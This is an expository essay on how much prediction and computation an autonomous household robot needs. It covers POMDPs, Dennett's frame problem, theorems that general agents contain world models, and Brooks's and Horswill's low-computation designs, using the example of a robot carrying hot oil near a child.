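# How much prediction and computation an autonomous robot needs to act reliably, and what the limits mean for its moral choices

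## What the question asks and the terms it needs

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, chooses its own movements and carries them out without a person steering it. Such machines have worked for years in factories and warehouses, where the layout hardly changes. It is harder to build a robot that works in places its builders have never seen, such as people's homes. There it has to choose within a fraction of a second, using sensors that miss things and only the computing power it can carry or reach over a network. Engineers and philosophers disagree about how much such a robot has to predict before it moves and how much computation the prediction takes. The disagreement also matters for ethics, because a robot that cannot foresee how its movements will affect people may choose badly when every movement carries a risk.

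### One cycle of a household robot

Our example is a robot that carries a pan of hot oil from the stove to the sink while a small child plays on the kitchen floor. Current products can't yet do this. The robotics company 1X plans to deliver its humanoid home robot NEO by December 2026, with remote help from 1X staff for tasks NEO cannot yet do alone, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026*. Fortune (2026) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. The newsletter Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* reports that 1X has built in safety layers that keep NEO from picking up anything heavy, hot or sharp. If that is right, NEO would not be able to pick up the pan.

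The cycle begins with sensing. The robot's cameras and joint sensors detect the counter, the pan and a child's legs beside the table. They do not show whether the child is about to run, whether the tiles are wet, or whether a second child stands behind the door. This condition, in which the sensors do not reveal everything that matters to the choice, is called partial observability. A record of earlier readings supplies some of the missing information, such as that the child went behind the table four seconds ago and has not come out.

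Next comes prediction, an estimate of what will happen. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, separates predictions that leave out the robot's own next action from predictions that take it as an input. "The child will probably go on crawling toward the ball" leaves it out. "If the robot keeps walking, the pan will pass 20 centimetres from the child's head" takes it in, and only a prediction of that sort lets the robot compare walking on with stopping. A model trained on videos with no record of the actions behind them averages over whatever actions the videos happened to contain, as Zhu points out, and this limits its use for control. Whatever in a robot lets it predict how its surroundings respond to its actions is its world model, whether engineers built it as a separate component or it sits implicitly in a trained network. (Zhu uses the term more loosely,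 for any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or choice.)

The robot then chooses its next action using its policy, which maps what it has sensed and its goal to an action. Some policies work by planning, which means comparing the predicted results of several actions. In model predictive control, the common engineering version of planning, the robot searches for the best sequence of actions over the next few steps, executes only the first, then senses and plans again, so new readings keep correcting the forecast. Other policies are trained networks that turn camera images directly into motor commands without comparing predicted results.

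The robot moves at the end of each cycle, and by then the kitchen has changed. Latency is the delay between sensing and the action based on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot walks at 0.5 metres per second, the child jumps up and runs toward it at 2 metres per second, and the latency is 0.4 seconds. The gap between them shrinks by a metre before the robot starts to respond. If it then needs another 0.6 seconds to stop and lift the pan out of reach, it has to predict the collision about a second ahead.

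### Four quantities that can come apart

The question "How much prediction does a robot need?" involves several quantities. Accuracy is how closely the robot's estimates match what happens. The horizon is how far ahead, in steps or seconds, the robot predicts or plans. In the kitchen above, flawless predictions with a horizon of half a second would be useless, while a rough estimate two seconds ahead ("the child is heading this way") might be enough. Accuracy tends to fall as the horizon grows. Davison (2008), in *Robot Science*, describes a robot that tracks its position only by counting wheel turns, so its uncertainty grows steadily with the distance it covers.

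The other two quantities are amounts of arithmetic. Computation in training is the arithmetic engineers use to produce the policy or the world model before deployment. Computation while acting is the arithmetic the robot uses between sensing and moving, on board or over its network link. Zhu describes how one can substitute for the other. A robot can use a world model to search for a good action at every step. Alternatively, engineers can use the model beforehand as a simulator to train a policy, which then selects the robot's actions directly without solving a planning problem each time. However, the policy inherits the simulator's mistakes, which are most likely in situations outside the training data.

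Only computation done while the robot is acting adds to latency. Because of this delay, a better forecast can lead to a worse outcome. If the robot spends an extra 0.3 seconds refining its estimate of the child's path, the child and the pan come another 75 centimetres closer. Any robot that has to move therefore normally relies on bounded prediction, meaning prediction limited by horizon, accuracy, sensing or computing time. The claim that robots need little prediction is unclear unless we know which of these limits is meant, because a robot can use very little computation in the kitchen after using an enormous amount in training.

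### The decision problem in symbols

The standard mathematical form of the cycle is the partially observable Markov decision process. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it over from operations research, with a robot lost in an office building as their example. It has six parts:

- $S$, the states: all the ways the kitchen could be, including the parts no camera shows.
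- $A$, the actions: step forward, stop, lift the pan, call out a warning.
- $T(s,a,s')$, the transition probabilities: how likely action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$, the reward: a number that scores taking action $a$ in state $s$, with a heavy penalty for a burn and a light one for a delay.
- $\Omega$, the observations the sensors can deliver.
- $O(s',a,o)$, the observation probabilities: how likely the robot is to receive observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

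"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, with no further influence from the past. Since the robot never has direct access to the state, it works with a belief state $b$, which assigns a probability to every state. After each action and observation it updates:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum combines predictions of where the action would have led from each possible starting state. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states that better fit the new observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

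Kaelbling and colleagues work through a row of four cells. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and moves east, an action that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the wrong way. It does not observe the goal. The probabilities for the four cells are now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in view, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. So two uninformative-looking observations have made the last cell the strong favourite, though certainty never arrives. The same arithmetic applies to the pan. If there is a 20% chance that a child is crouching behind the table, and the camera misses a crouching child three times in ten, an empty-looking image brings the chance down to about 7%. With hot oil that is still high enough to justify a pause and a look round the corner. The framework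 treats looking as an action like any other, since every action both changes the world and yields information. (A robot may learn that a corridor is a dead end, Kaelbling and colleagues remark, from the crash.)

The robot's task is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward. Zhu writes this for a robot that has to cope with many environments $e$ (different homes, say) and many tasks $g$; with $k$ for the number of steps a task lasts, it reads

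$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{e,g}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for task $g$. This defines a good choice without telling anyone how to compute it. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world behaves, and a list of all its states. A robot in a strange kitchen has neither, and even with both in hand, exact planning can cost far more computation than the moment allows.

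### Reliability and the word "varied"

Reliability is the probability that a robot acts without failure over a stated amount of use in a stated range of settings. A reliability figure means little unless both are given. Suppose a robot carries hot pans to the sink three times a day, and each trip independently has a 99.9% chance of success. Its chance of completing a year's 1,095 trips without failure is $0.999^{1095}$, or about 33%. To raise that chance to 99%, the probability of failure on each trip would have to be no more than about 1 in 109,000.

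The range of settings matters even more. An unfamiliar setting is a place, object, task or event unlike those the robot was built or trained for. Suppose 95% of trips are in familiar kitchens, where the robot fails once in 100,000 trips, and 5% are in unfamiliar ones, where it fails once in 100. The overall failure rate is then about one in 2,000, and the unfamiliar kitchens account for 98% of the failures. Cutting the failure rate in familiar kitchens tenfold would barely change the overall rate. An average such as Zhu's can hide this problem, because a policy may score well across a thousand homes and still fail every time in the one with a glass door.

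"Varied situations" is the demanding part of the question because nobody can write down in advance everything a robot will need to know. Davison repeats David Bisset's distinction between appliances and robots: a washing machine's workspace is inside the machine, while a domestic robot's is outside it, open to furniture, pets, weather and people. Davison imagines a robot that its owner has just unpacked and switched on in a living room it has no map of. To start work, it already needs a lot of background knowledge, such as that wet floors are slippery and that things near the edge of a table tend to fall off.

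### The frame problem

Even a robot with all that knowledge would have to find the right piece of it in time. The philosopher Dennett made this point in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots.

The first robot, R1, has its spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon from the room will bring the battery out, and pulls it. The bomb is on the same wagon. R1 has that fact stored but does not infer that the bomb will come out too. Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an act before performing it. R1D1 has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on a proof about how many turns the wheels will make, when the bomb explodes. The next model, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside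 the room, adding irrelevant consequences to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

R2D1's designers had made relevance one more thing for the robot to compute. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who explains that this cannot work in a system of ordinary logic because extra axioms only add conclusions. The machine still derives everything it derived before, plus many statements about what does not matter.

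The name "frame problem" comes from a narrower puzzle that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. These rules alone don't imply that an object painted blue is still blue after someone moves it to the garden. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour. For $M$ actions and $N$ properties, the number of such axioms approaches $MN$, so a hundred actions and a thousand properties would need nearly 100,000. Logicians have since found ways to write a single default rule, which allows exceptions, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. The encyclopedia describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

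A separate problem, the problem of relevance, is how a machine can confine its computation to the consequences that matter when what matters depends on the situation. A spoon left in a pan moves with the pan, which is trivial unless the handle sticks out at the height of a child's hand. Many programs save computation by updating only the facts tied to their goal, so they can miss this danger. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem in this wide sense, as the difficulty of explaining how a physical system can act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context. McCarthy (1985), in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, had earlier objected to stretching his term this way. He proposed to keep "frame problem" for the narrower, solved problem and liked Drew McDermott's label, "prediction problem", for the wider one.

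That label understates Dennett's argument. He supposes that R1D1 has the correct probability for every effect of every act, such as 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. R1D1 still has to pick out the one number that matters before time runs out, so perfect accuracy doesn't reduce the computation it must do while acting. Davison concludes that no clever technique removes the restriction, and that at some point a robot has to accept a risk and act.

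How widely the story applies is open to dispute, because it describes machines that store facts as sentences and reason through them one by one. A trained network never lists what it ignores, because training has already determined which inputs affect its output. Finding out whether training did this correctly for a kitchen unlike any in the data requires testing, not a thought experiment. People are imperfect at this too. Dennett suspects that they rely on sloppy planning, remembered stories of other people's blunders, and frequent checks along the way.

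### Four answers, and the moral version of the question

Four views compete over how much prediction and computation a reliable robot needs:

- A robot that reliably reaches many different goals must have a predictive world model, whether or not anyone designed one into it.
- A robot can act well with little prediction, because quick reactions to fresh sensor readings do most of the work.
- Computation in training can replace computation while acting, so a robot with enough practice behind it needs only a fast policy in the kitchen.
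- Some events defy prediction and exact planning takes too long, so a robot has to ration its computation and settle for choices that are good enough.

Some of these can be true together. A trained network might contain a world model and still act without planning.

How much a robot can predict matters more when it faces a hard moral choice, one in which every available action risks serious harm to someone or breaks an important duty. Suppose a robot carrying hot oil slips on wet tiles, with a child to its left and the child's grandfather to its right. The direction of the fall determines who gets burned, and the robot can weigh the two outcomes only as well as it can predict them. On an ordinary trip, it can correct a bad step in the next control cycle, but here the next cycle comes too late. Engineers usually provide a fallback action, a preset safe response such as stopping, for when a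 robot cannot judge the situation, but stopping mid-stumble would still spill the oil.

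## The view that a reliable robot must have a predictive model

People who hold the first of the four views think that no robot can reliably reach many different goals without a world model. A robot that has carried a hundred pans from the stove to the sink may have a good response for every moment of that trip. But if its owner wants the pan out on the balcony, its practice doesn't cover the raised sill of the balcony door. With a world model, the robot can predict that stepping over the sill will tilt the pan.

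### From sense-plan-act to LeCun's proposal

The earliest mobile robots followed a design called sense-plan-act. The robot updates a stored description of its surroundings, searches for a sequence of actions that would reach the goal, and carries it out. Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, worked this way, and its programmers had to write down what each action changes. In Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990, the machine learned these effects from experience. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) credits Dyna with joining real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. It also argues that a world model has to cover what the robot's actions can change and the hidden facts that matter to the choice, but doesn't have to copy the world in full.

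Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known modern case for this view in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He asks how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and answers that people have already learned world models they can apply to the task. In his proposed machine, one module estimates the present state, a world model predicts how that state would change under a candidate sequence of actions, and a cost module scores the predicted states. An actor module searches for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The predictions leave out unpredictable detail, so our robot's model would predict that the child will reach the table but not how her sleeve will crease. LeCun also allows a quicker mode in which a trained policy acts directly from perception, and he suggests training that policy on the results of earlier planning.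 His robot therefore needs a world model but doesn't have to consult it before every movement.

These are reasons to think that a world model helps, but it is harder to show that a robot needs one. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) cites the good-regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970) as the classical attempt. The theorem holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that Conant and Ashby proved much less. They showed that, under strong assumptions, a controller that keeps its surroundings as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. But a robot can do that without a model of its surroundings, for example by standing still in every state.

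### What the theorem claims

Richens and his colleagues at Google DeepMind also offer a theorem. It applies to the decision process from the previous section, but without a reward and with the full state visible to the robot. The process has a finite set of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities, written $P_{ss'}(a)$ here instead of $T(s,a,s')$, never change, and the robot can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A world model is any estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

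A simple goal is a set of states, or of states paired with actions, that the robot must reach now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can be arranged in a fixed sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth $n$. The robot can also be given alternative sequences, and it succeeds if it completes any one of them. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

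Competence has a single measure, the failure rate $\delta$. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, the robot's chance of success must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid \pi)\;\ge\;(1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}\Pr(\text{success}\mid \pi')$$

where $\pi$ is the robot's policy and the maximum runs over all possible policies. The comparison is with the best that anyone could do. If no policy could get the pan to the balcony more than half the time, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ needs to manage it only 45% of the time. A low $\delta$ is therefore not the same thing as high reliability.

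The theorem applies regardless of how engineers built or trained the robot. Anyone who can find out which action such a robot would take first under various goals can calculate the transition probabilities from those actions, to within a stated error. The robot's policy must therefore contain those probabilities.

### How a choice gives away a probability

Suppose a tester wants to find out, from the robot's choices alone, how likely a pan is to slide when the robot sets it on the draining board. The tester gives the robot an either-or goal that involves setting the pan down 50 times. If the robot begins by raising its left arm, it succeeds only if the pan slides at most $k$ times. If it begins by raising its right arm, it succeeds only if the pan slides more than $k$ times. The robot can't influence the slides, because the goal fixes how it sets the pan down, so it can improve its chances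 only by picking the more likely outcome at the start.

The tester then asks about $k=0$, $k=1$ and so on. Suppose the true chance of a slide is 0.3. At $k=14$, "more than 14" has a 55% chance and "at most 14" has 45%, so a perfect robot raises its right arm. At $k=15$, "at most 15" has a 57% chance, so the robot switches to its left. The switch comes at the median number of slides, 15, and dividing that by 50 gives 0.3. The tester needs to see only the robot's first movement, so the robot never has to set the pan down.

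An imperfect robot may not switch sides at exactly the right $k$. With $\delta = 0.25$, it may pick the less likely side whenever that side's chance is at least three quarters of the other's, which here happens at $k=14$ and $k=15$. It must still choose correctly at $k=13$ and $k=16$, so the tester's estimate stays between 0.28 and 0.32. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole model. The proof requires competence only at these either-or goals, not at every conceivable goal.

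### The error bound and rare events

The 50 attempts correspond to a depth of 101, because each attempt consists of two sub-goals (set the pan down, get the stated outcome) and the opening choice adds one. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\bigl(1-P_{ss'}(a)\bigr)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error limit shrinks as the robot gets better (smaller $\delta$) or copes with longer chains of sub-goals (larger $n$). For $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$ the denominator is 90, which gives these values:

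| Chance of the outcome | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 |

The error in the last row is nearly five times the probability itself, so a robot can meet the guarantee while treating the event as impossible. In the pan example, a one-in-a-thousand slide most likely never happens in 50 attempts, so the robot picks "at most $k$" every time, as it would if slides were impossible. A robot with $\delta=0.1$ could treat every outcome with a chance below about 1.5% as impossible and still pass all of these either-or tests. Richens and colleagues accept that for any imperfect agent, or any finite depth, there can be low-probability transitions the agent never has to learn.

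That is a serious gap for a household robot. If the child has a one-in-a-thousand chance of darting into the robot's path on each trip, and the robot makes three trips a day, this will happen about once a year. To guarantee an error of at most a tenth of that one-in-a-thousand probability, the robot would have to be competent at goals about 222,000 sub-goals deep. The theorem also ignores how bad an outcome is, so a burn and a dropped spoon with the same probability get the same error limit.

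In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a different bound for single transitions, but it doesn't close the gap. With the same $n$ and $\delta$, the largest possible error for an even chance falls from 0.075 to about 0.037, but for the one-in-a-thousand event it rises slightly, to about 0.006.

A different set of goals could force a robot to learn about a rare event. If someone asks it to bring the event about, and only one action ever does so, a competent robot must know which action that is. I conclude, as Nayebi (2026) does from a related set of theorems in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, that no result of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

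### Imperfect agents

Real robots do well at some goals and fail completely at others, and a single complete failure raises $\delta$ to 1, which makes the bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated world of 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and recovered each agent's model from its choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but at a maximum depth of 50 the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained.

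This result is encouraging for the method but weak evidence about robots in general. The agents in the experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, so there was a model to recover. The experiment shows that a tester can recover such a model from outside when the agent is imperfect, but it can't show that a policy trained without a model would contain one.

Nayebi's proof allows for imperfect agents. He makes the more realistic assumption that the agent does well only on average over the test goals, and he derives a limit on the average error. But the average error can be small even when the error is large for the one transition in which somebody gets burned.

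Lu and colleagues start from the unevenness. They consider an imperfect agent that has no memory and chooses its actions from the present state alone. They prove that for any failure rate below 1, there is a goal deep enough that the agent fails at a higher rate. So no such agent is competent at every goal, however deep. They conclude that agents have accurate models only in pieces, around the transitions they handle well. In a maze of 625 cells, they placed a key and a door at transitions where the agent's implied model had passed their accuracy test, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test, the agent often got stuck in loops.

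For a household robot, this claim is more useful than the original one. The robot needs an accurate model of what happens when it carries hot oil past a child, but its model of the curtains can be quite inaccurate. To run the test, however, engineers need the true transition probability or a good estimate of it. They might get this from a simulator or a laboratory kitchen, but they won't have it for a stranger's home.

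### Robots that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues show that a better proof could not fix this. Even if a myopic agent, which cares only about the state immediately after its next action, is optimal at every goal of this sort, its choices put no limit on what any transition probability could be.

To choose well for one step, a robot only needs to rank its actions. If it has to keep a pan level at the next instant, it must know which movement is most likely to do so, but not whether the chance is 90% or 20%. The paper proves this using a world in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is optimal there, whatever the probabilities are, and someone who sees only the robot's choices can't rule out that it is in such a world.

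This leaves some room for Rodney Brooks's opposing claim that the world is its own best model, but less than it may seem, because "immediate" means one step of the robot's control cycle. If the robot acts ten times a second, the collision it had to foresee a second ahead is ten steps away. A string of one-step choices might still avoid the collision if each keeps enough distance from the child, and the theorem does not exclude this. It rules out only a robot that is competent at long, varied chains of goals but whose policy lacks the information in a model.

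### Randomness, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof assumes that the robot sees everything and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and simplifies the goals.

Randomness makes it harder to infer a predictive model from an agent's choices. A robot that flips a coin on every either-or goal achieves at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything, so Cifuentes must require $\delta < 1/2$. His bound is also looser. For 50 attempts and $\delta=0.1$, it allows an error of about 0.12 for an event with an even chance and about 0.036 for the one-in-a-thousand event, which is 36 times that event's probability.

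Cifuentes's simpler goals each offer a choice between only two sequences, such as one slide or several non-slides in a row. In the original proof, a goal such as "at most 25 slides in 50 attempts" covers more than 600 trillion orderings of slides and non-slides, any of which counts as success. If a perfect robot prefers one slide to four non-slides in a row, the chance of a slide must be above 0.276, and if it prefers three non-slides in a row to one slide, the chance must be below 0.318. These two choices are enough to locate the true value of 0.3 quite well. With more questions, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n/n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the general bound. Richens and colleagues used a similar shortcut in their experiment, but without this guarantee. Cifuentes's result strengthens the view because it shows that a less versatile robot must also contain a model.

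Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomised agents still holds under partial observability, when the robot's sensors miss things, even if every state looks identical to it. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the right place for each attempt, and wandering is as good as any other way of getting there. The only informed choice the robot makes is the first one, and it can achieve a goal without being able to detect that it has. The result therefore doesn't imply that a blind robot must understand its kitchen.

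Cifuentes acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this set-up. It might not hold if the robot were penalized for taking time, and a robot carrying hot oil can't wander. The goals are also defined by the true state of the world. If they were defined by sensor readings, a robot whose sensors always gave the same reading could be optimal with no model at all. People care whether someone was actually burned, but engineers often have only sensor readings to score the robot by.

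Nayebi treats hidden states differently, using tests that concern observations. Each test is a bet on whether a series of actions will lead to certain sensor readings. Doing well on these bets requires memory, because the robot has to distinguish between two past sequences of readings if they call for clearly different bets. In the kitchen, "the child went behind the table" and "the child left the room" can end in the same empty-looking image, and a robot that doesn't remember which happened will bet badly in one of the two cases. Nayebi agrees that success on the bets doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities, since different hidden worlds can produce the same readings. His result is still closer than Cifuentes's to what a household robot needs, because it connects success with something like the belief state.

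### Where the assumptions fail in a kitchen

Two of the theorem's assumptions about the world, that it has finitely many states and that its transition probabilities stay fixed, are acceptable approximations. Objects in a kitchen can be in infinitely many positions, but engineers can round these to the nearest centimetre. Spilling water on the tiles changes the transition probabilities, but engineers can make "the tiles are wet" part of the state. The result is an enormous number of states, each with its own probabilities to learn.

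The proof also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, because the robot has to return to the same state for each new attempt. This excludes some realistic control problems. In a kitchen with hot oil, for example, a robot that lets a child get burned cannot return to the state in which the child was unhurt. Nayebi, who also makes the assumption, disagrees, writing that it excludes worlds with permanently cut-off regions but not realistic control problems.

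Suppose the outcome is a burn. After the first burn, the robot cannot try again from the original state, so "more than one burn in 50 attempts" is impossible whatever the chance of a burn. Under this restriction, the robot's choices when given the either-or goals reveal only whether a burn is more likely than not. Its choices would be the same whether the chance was one in a thousand or four in ten.

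Cifuentes's simpler goals would work better here, since a choice between one burn and a long run of safe passes requires at most one burn. But the test is informative only if the robot would burn the child when that is the easier way to succeed. A robot designed to refuse harmful goals will fail at them, so the theorem guarantees nothing about its knowledge of burns, which is where a safety engineer would most want a guarantee. The robot may well have that knowledge anyway. Richens and colleagues note that their method can underestimate what an agent knows, and that searching a network's internal activity might find knowledge its choices don't reveal.

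The theorem is also limited because its general agent pursues new goals in one unchanging environment, whereas our robot must also enter new environments. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt (2024) and conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge. In a single kitchen, a robot may get by on knowing that a red light goes with a hot plate, without knowing which causes which. In a kitchen where the bulb has blown, it needs to know that the plate gets hot without the light. So for unfamiliar settings, the claim that a robot needs a predictive model probably becomes stronger, but the model this theorem guarantees isn't enough.

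### Information and computation

The theorem shows what information a competent policy contains. It does not show how much computation the robot needs, in training or while acting, or whether the robot makes predictions before it moves. Richens and colleagues state this last limit, saying they prove that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Suppose a robot had a giant table that listed the best action for every goal and every history. A tester could recover the full set of transition probabilities from the table by asking either-or questions, but the robot would never predict anything, and its only computation while acting would be finding the right row. Nobody could build such a table because, as Cifuentes points out, the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. A trained network is a compressed substitute for the table, and the proof doesn't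 show whether the compression involves anything like running a model forward.

The theorem therefore gives less support to LeCun's design than its proponents suggest. Richens and colleagues argue that, since learning a world model is unavoidable, engineers lose a main reason to leave it out and may as well build it explicitly, so that they can inspect it and plan with it. But an engineer who prefers to train policies directly can conclude from the same proof that there is no need to design a model, because training a policy to be sufficiently competent will produce one.

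Neither engineer can avoid the work of acquiring the information. According to Richens and colleagues, training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. If an environment is too open, or the data too few, for anyone to learn such a model, no robot can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there. The robot will have to learn some of what it needs while operating, and it can learn no faster than it can interact with the environment.

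## The view that a robot can act well with little prediction

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, looked at the same early robots and concluded that their world models were the problem. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) points out that Shakey, the Cart at Stanford and Hilare in Toulouse could all use the most powerful computers available, because the computers were not on board. The robots were still very slow, even though people had simplified the rooms for them and almost nothing in the rooms moved. Most computing time went into interpreting sensor readings and building the model, and relatively little into planning and acting. The Cart also lost track of its position because the shadows moved with the sun.

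Brooks's alternative was to store as little as possible and keep looking. A stored description goes out of date when something moves, but a new camera image is only a fraction of a second old. If the child has crawled out from behind the table since the robot last updated its model, any plan based on the model is wrong, but a robot that only checks whether something is close to the pan will still stop. Brooks summed this up in the slogan that the world is its own best model. He also argues that complete internal models are impossible to obtain, and that people spend most of the day on routine activity rather than solving problems. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of his work, quotes him as ruling out explicit goals and traditional AI representations but accepting "partial models of the world".

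### The subsumption architecture

In sense-plan-act, every movement has to wait for the model and the plan. In Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture, engineers divide the robot's control into behaviours, each with its own path from the sensors to the motors. A behaviour is a small network of finite state machines, simple programs that are always in one of a few conditions and change condition when a signal arrives. Gat explains in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the only way to combine behaviours in this design is to have a higher layer replace a message on its way into or out of a lower one.

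Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers:

- The bottom layer kept the robot away from things. It treated each sonar echo as a push, stronger for nearer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. Allen stood still in an empty room and backed away when somebody walked up to it.
- The middle layer made the robot wander by choosing a new random heading every ten seconds or so.
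- The top layer looked for distant open space and replaced the random heading with one that led there.

None of these layers contained a map or a forecast of what people would do. The robot did not always go where the top layer directed it, because the bottom layer kept steering it around obstacles. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, the top layer used odometry, a record of how far the wheels had turned, to track where the robot had gone, and then sent corrections. Allen therefore used feedback for a task that an earlier robot would have handled with prediction.

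Allen's program ran on a separate computer, but later robots carried their own modest hardware. Genghis walked on six legs, with 12 motors, 21 sensors and no central controller. Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices at MIT, had 24 slow 8-bit processors. According to Gat, these robots moved quickly around the lab while the sense-plan-act robots were still computing their plans.

Herbert was fast but not reliable. Gat found no record that it ever retrieved a can without a fault, and he knew of no later subsumption robot that matched its abilities. He quotes two roboticists, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture. They found that upper layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller. Very similar states of the world could also call for different reactions depending on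 the context. For example, a robot holding a pan can let a child come close if the pan is empty but not if it contains hot oil, although the sonar readings are the same.

Simple hardware was not the cause, because a robot called Tooth had even less and did better. Tooth ran on two 8-bit microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Its software also had layers, but the higher ones gave the lower ones input or advice instead of overriding them. Gat reports that Tooth and an outdoor robot with the same kind of software, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. (Herbert's task was harder, as he acknowledges.)

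This is good evidence that a robot can do a simple job with very little computation, but weak evidence that it can be reliable enough to handle hot oil. Sixty successes in a row are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of one in 20, but the robot with the pan must fail no more than about once in 109,000 trials. Tooth also had just one job, and giving it another would have required rewriting its program.

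### Cheap vision and the assumptions behind it

Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* gives the most careful explanation of why so little computation sometimes suffices. His example is his own robot, Polly, which gave simple tours of MIT's AI laboratory. To avoid obstacles, Polly had to determine whether there was more free floor to its left or to its right. The standard method is to match features between images from two cameras, calculate how far away each feature is, and work out which parts of the floor are clear. This takes a lot of computation, and it can't measure the distance to a plain carpet, which has no features to match.

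Polly's program uses the carpet's plainness instead. In each column of a single image, it starts at the bottom and moves up until it reaches a pixel with visible texture. It treats everything below that pixel as carpet, and the robot turns toward the side where the strip of carpet is taller. A low-end personal computer of that era could do this in real time.

The method works because of some simple geometry. If a level camera with focal length $f$ is at height $h$, a point on the floor at distance $Z$ appears $fh/Z$ below the centre of the image. Nearer points therefore always appear lower. Polly doesn't know any distance in metres, but it only has to compare left with right, and for that the order is enough. Horswill proves this for a tilted camera too, and he identifies two assumptions that the method needs. The ground-plane constraint requires every obstacle to rest on a flat floor and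 not to stick out beyond its base. The background-texture constraint requires an evenly lit floor with no coarse markings, and obstacles that have such markings. (A plain obstacle will do if it is fully in view and differs from the floor in brightness.)

We can use these assumptions to predict how Polly's method would fail in a kitchen. On patterned tiles, the robot would detect obstacles everywhere and refuse to move, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. A table is more dangerous because its top sticks out beyond its legs. Suppose the camera is 1 metre above the floor and the table's edge is 0.7 metres high and 1 metre away. In an image column that falls between the legs, the edge appears $0.3f$ below the centre, where a point on the floor about 3.3 metres away would appear. The robot would detect more than 3 metres of free floor and drive the pan into the table.

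Horswill turns this kind of reasoning into a general method. He starts with a general mechanism $g$ and simplifies it step by step into a specialized one $s$. Each step is valid only in environments that satisfy some constraint $C_i$. If the habitat $H$ of a mechanism is the set of environments in which it works, then

$$H_s \supseteq H_g \cap C_1 \cap C_2 \cap \dots \cap C_n$$

The simplified mechanism works wherever the general one does, as long as all the constraints hold. Each constraint is tied to a particular simplification, so engineers can tell which part to replace when a constraint fails. For example, if the carpet has a pattern but also a distinctive colour, they can detect the floor by colour and keep the rest of the method.

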